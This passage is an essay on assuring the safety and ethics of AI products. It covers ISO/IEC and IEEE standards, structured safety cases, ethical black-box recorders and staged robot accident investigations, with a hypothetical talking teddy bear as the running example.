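Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, sorts AI components by how far existing functional safety standards can be applied to them and by how they affect the safety function. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a set of specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide some. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and calls for a structured safety argument and for monitoring on the road. It is a "publicly available specification",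 a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years, so its review is due in 2027.

None of these documents would help the toymaker much with what the bear says. Its filter is a safeguard, like a light curtain, and they could set a target failure rate for it. But the integrity levels depend on how badly people could be injured, and nobody has agreed on equivalent levels for frightening a child.

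### Safety cases

In July 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After the public inquiry, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is acceptably safe. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) explain how such a case works in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. It starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting. An argument breaks this claim into smaller and smaller claims until a test result, an inspection or a calculation can support each one. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, in a notation that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

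Unlike a risk table, this structure lets a critic see which evidence supports which claim. If a test turns out to be worthless, anyone can follow the branches upwards to find which claims have lost support.

Porter and colleagues, of the York group, want to extend the method from safety to ethics. Their top claim is that using a system will be ethically acceptable, meaning that the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Three lines of argument cover benefits, unjustified harm and human autonomy. A fourth, on justice, combines their results and concerns whether benefits, risks and restrictions are distributed fairly across everyone affected. The justice argument sits directly below the top claim, so a large total benefit cannot by itself justify unfair treatment of one group. Transparency supports all four arguments by giving readers grounds to believe them.

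Suppose the toymaker claims that children aged five to eight can use its bear at home for up to twenty minutes a day, and that nobody could reasonably object. With invented evidence, its case might look like this:

| Principle | Smaller claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Children talk more than they do with an ordinary bear | A three-month trial with 60 families | The novelty may wear off |
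| Harm | At most 1 conversation in 100,000 contains anything unsuitable | 300,000 simulated conversations without a failure | A language model played the child |
| Autonomy | A child can stop without pressure from the bear | 500 test goodbyes, none of which led to a plea to stay | Adults did the testing |
| Justice | No group of children gets much more of the risk or less of the benefit | The trial results for each group | Only four children had a speech impairment |
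| Transparency | Parents can find out what the company tested | A two-page summary that most parents in the trial understood | It leaves out the tests that failed |

The last column is the most useful one. If a nursery teacher points out that real children mumble, change the subject and repeat rude words to see what happens, the 300,000 conversations behind the claim about harm become weak evidence about real use. The top claim then fails unless the company finds better evidence. A risk matrix would have recorded a low likelihood without giving the teacher anything specific to challenge.

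Porter and colleagues illustrate their pattern with an imaginary robot taxi service. They don't specify how a team should carry out the analysis at each stage, and they leave responsibility to a separate argument. They also answer Luke Munn, who calls ethical principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Their replies to the first two charges are fairly good, since anyone writing a case has to define its terms and tie them to engineering evidence. They answer the third only with the hope that regulators will come to demand such cases.

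A safety case can also be bad. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in the air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. People who set out to show that a product is acceptable tend to find that it is, and this seems at least as likely with a toy already advertised for Christmas. Someone outside the team should therefore get the case early and be asked to look for flaws in it.

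### The ethical black box

When a robot hurts someone despite these precautions, investigators need to know what it did. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) propose a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder that securely stores sensor readings, movements and control decisions. They call it ethical because they think it would be unethical not to have one. The first draft of their open standard specified only which data to store and in what format, as Winfield (2022) acknowledged when he asked for comments.

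The recorder is of limited use without an investigation. In an earlier framework, Winfield and colleagues model these investigations on those in aviation and healthcare, where investigators ask what happened, why, and how to stop it from happening again. Aviation keeps its investigations separate from assigning blame so that witnesses speak freely.

The framework includes an invented case about Rose, an elderly woman who falls in her kitchen while her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The investigators list the facts and test each suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would have been the same without it. The robot did not cause the fall. Its sensors were damaged, almost certainly because a cleaner had wiped it with disinfectant, as instructed. But working sensors would not have been enough, because the alarm had to pass through a home hub whose connection kept failing. The alarm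 bracelet, which Rose had forgotten to put on, also depended on that hub. The robot had detected the fault and asked aloud for help, but only Rose could hear it, and she probably did not understand the problem. The first recommendations are therefore a backup connection and a message to an engineer, whereas a designer who looked only at the robot would probably have improved its sensors.

RoboTIPS, a research project based in Bristol and Oxford, then tested the approach on staged accidents with real robots. The team had first tried the witness interviews online, asking volunteers to imagine finding Rose on the floor (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021, *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*). It staged the first laboratory accident in 2022. Another case involved a girl who had become attached to a robot dog. It is the closest to the teddy bear because the harm was psychological. The recorder's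 data helped investigators find the cause.

The third accident, in February 2024, involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account. Volunteers played warehouse workers. "Paul", who wore the exoskeleton, got into a scuffle with his supervisor "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul went on working alone against advice, and a box fell on his face. Two investigators who did not know the script then interviewed everyone and read the recorder's data.

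They soon realised they had two accidents to explain. They correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, which the organisers had arranged. They could not tell whether Paul had pushed Mike in the first. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but the muscle sensor readings were missing because of an unplanned fault. The recommendations included an alarm for failed muscle sensors and a design that does not freeze under load when the power fails.

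The finding about the power is a little uncertain. Winfield and colleagues describe the log as unambiguous because every value dropped to zero, but they also report that a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. They recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to tell the two apart. The recorder also took only one reading a second, so it could miss a box falling a metre, which takes less than half a second.

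The investigators found the muscle data hard to interpret and wished the team had included an exoskeleton expert. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, though they also saw a danger in this, because a log is persuasive but incomplete. According to *New paper* (Winfield, 2024), the same lead investigator, an authority on accidents in aviation and healthcare, handled all three cases. The trials are therefore good evidence that a skilled investigator can use such a recorder, but they do not show how an ordinary toy company would manage.

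For a talking bear, the most important data would be what the child and the bear say to each other, which is also the most private. A recorder that overwrites itself after a few hours protects the child's privacy but would be useless for investigating a harm that builds up over months. The toymaker could keep a much smaller record for longer, such as how many minutes the child plays each day and how often the child tries to stop. Such a record would also have helped in Joan's case, because nothing unusual happened in her flat on any single day.

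### Watching the product after release

A safety case describes the product as it was when the case was written. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make their approval of military AI conditional on continued checks, at regular intervals and after particular events. They divide the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance, and the last phase continues while the system is in use. Chance and colleagues likewise argue that systems whose behaviour changes need monitoring while they run, because tests before release cannot cover behaviour that develops later.

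The toymaker could run the same 500 test conversations every night, because its supplier may change the language model without warning. If the number of failures exceeded a limit set before launch, every bear would switch to recorded stories until someone found the cause. A new version could go to a hundred families first and to everyone else a week later. Someone also needs to be responsible for complaints, preferably a person whose bonus does not depend on sales.

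### How far practice has joined up

There seems to be no published survey of how many organisations carry out ethical risk assessments or use the IEEE standards. The evidence is mostly individual cases, such as Purrble, the hospital disinfection robot and the companies that tried IEEE 7000. People who helped to develop or promote the methods reported many of these cases. One review suggests that the standards are little known even to engineers looking for such documents. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering* states that, as far as its authors knew, IEEE had published no standards directly related to "Responsible AI", and it lists only projects approved in 2023 and 2024, although IEEE 7000 and 7001 were already in print. A single review is weak evidence, and its authors may have read the phrase narrowly.

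IEEE 7001 has not settled the vocabulary either. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still finds no universally accepted definitions of transparency or explainability.

Kapusta and colleagues observe that AI developers often ignore the large literature on safety and risk, and that much of it was designed only for direct physical injury. A chatbot team may therefore never have heard of a safety case, while a machinery engineer may know safety cases well but have no way to use them for harms involving a child's trust.

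Safety engineering has institutions that ethics guidance mostly lacks, such as independent assessors. Certification generally depends on conformance with standards, as Winfield and Studley (2023) point out in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*. Nobody can claim compliance with BS 8611, so an assessor cannot certify conformance with it. IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme is a partial exception to this lack of certification in ethics guidance.

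Safety engineers also have far more data about what goes wrong. According to Winfield and colleagues, staff in England's National Health Service report over two million safety incidents a year, of which around 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. Hospitals and airlines also investigate near misses. No comparable system collects reports from parents whose child has become miserable because of a toy, and many parents would not think of that as an incident.

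The largest difference is the power to stop a release. Porter and colleagues point out that regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare often want to see an assurance case before they approve a system. A team that follows BS 8611 can conclude that its bear should not talk, but the sales director can overrule it. Companies could change this themselves by giving one person outside the product team a veto and requiring any decision to override it to go to the board in writing.

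Ethics guidance gives safety engineers a much longer list of harms and of people who might suffer them, including some who never bought the product. Porter and colleagues start their argument with the benefits and ask who receives them, whereas a conventional safety case can be flawless even if nobody needs the machine. Under their pattern, the toymaker would have to document, with evidence, what benefit a talking bear gives a child that a silent one does not, before anyone looked at the filter.
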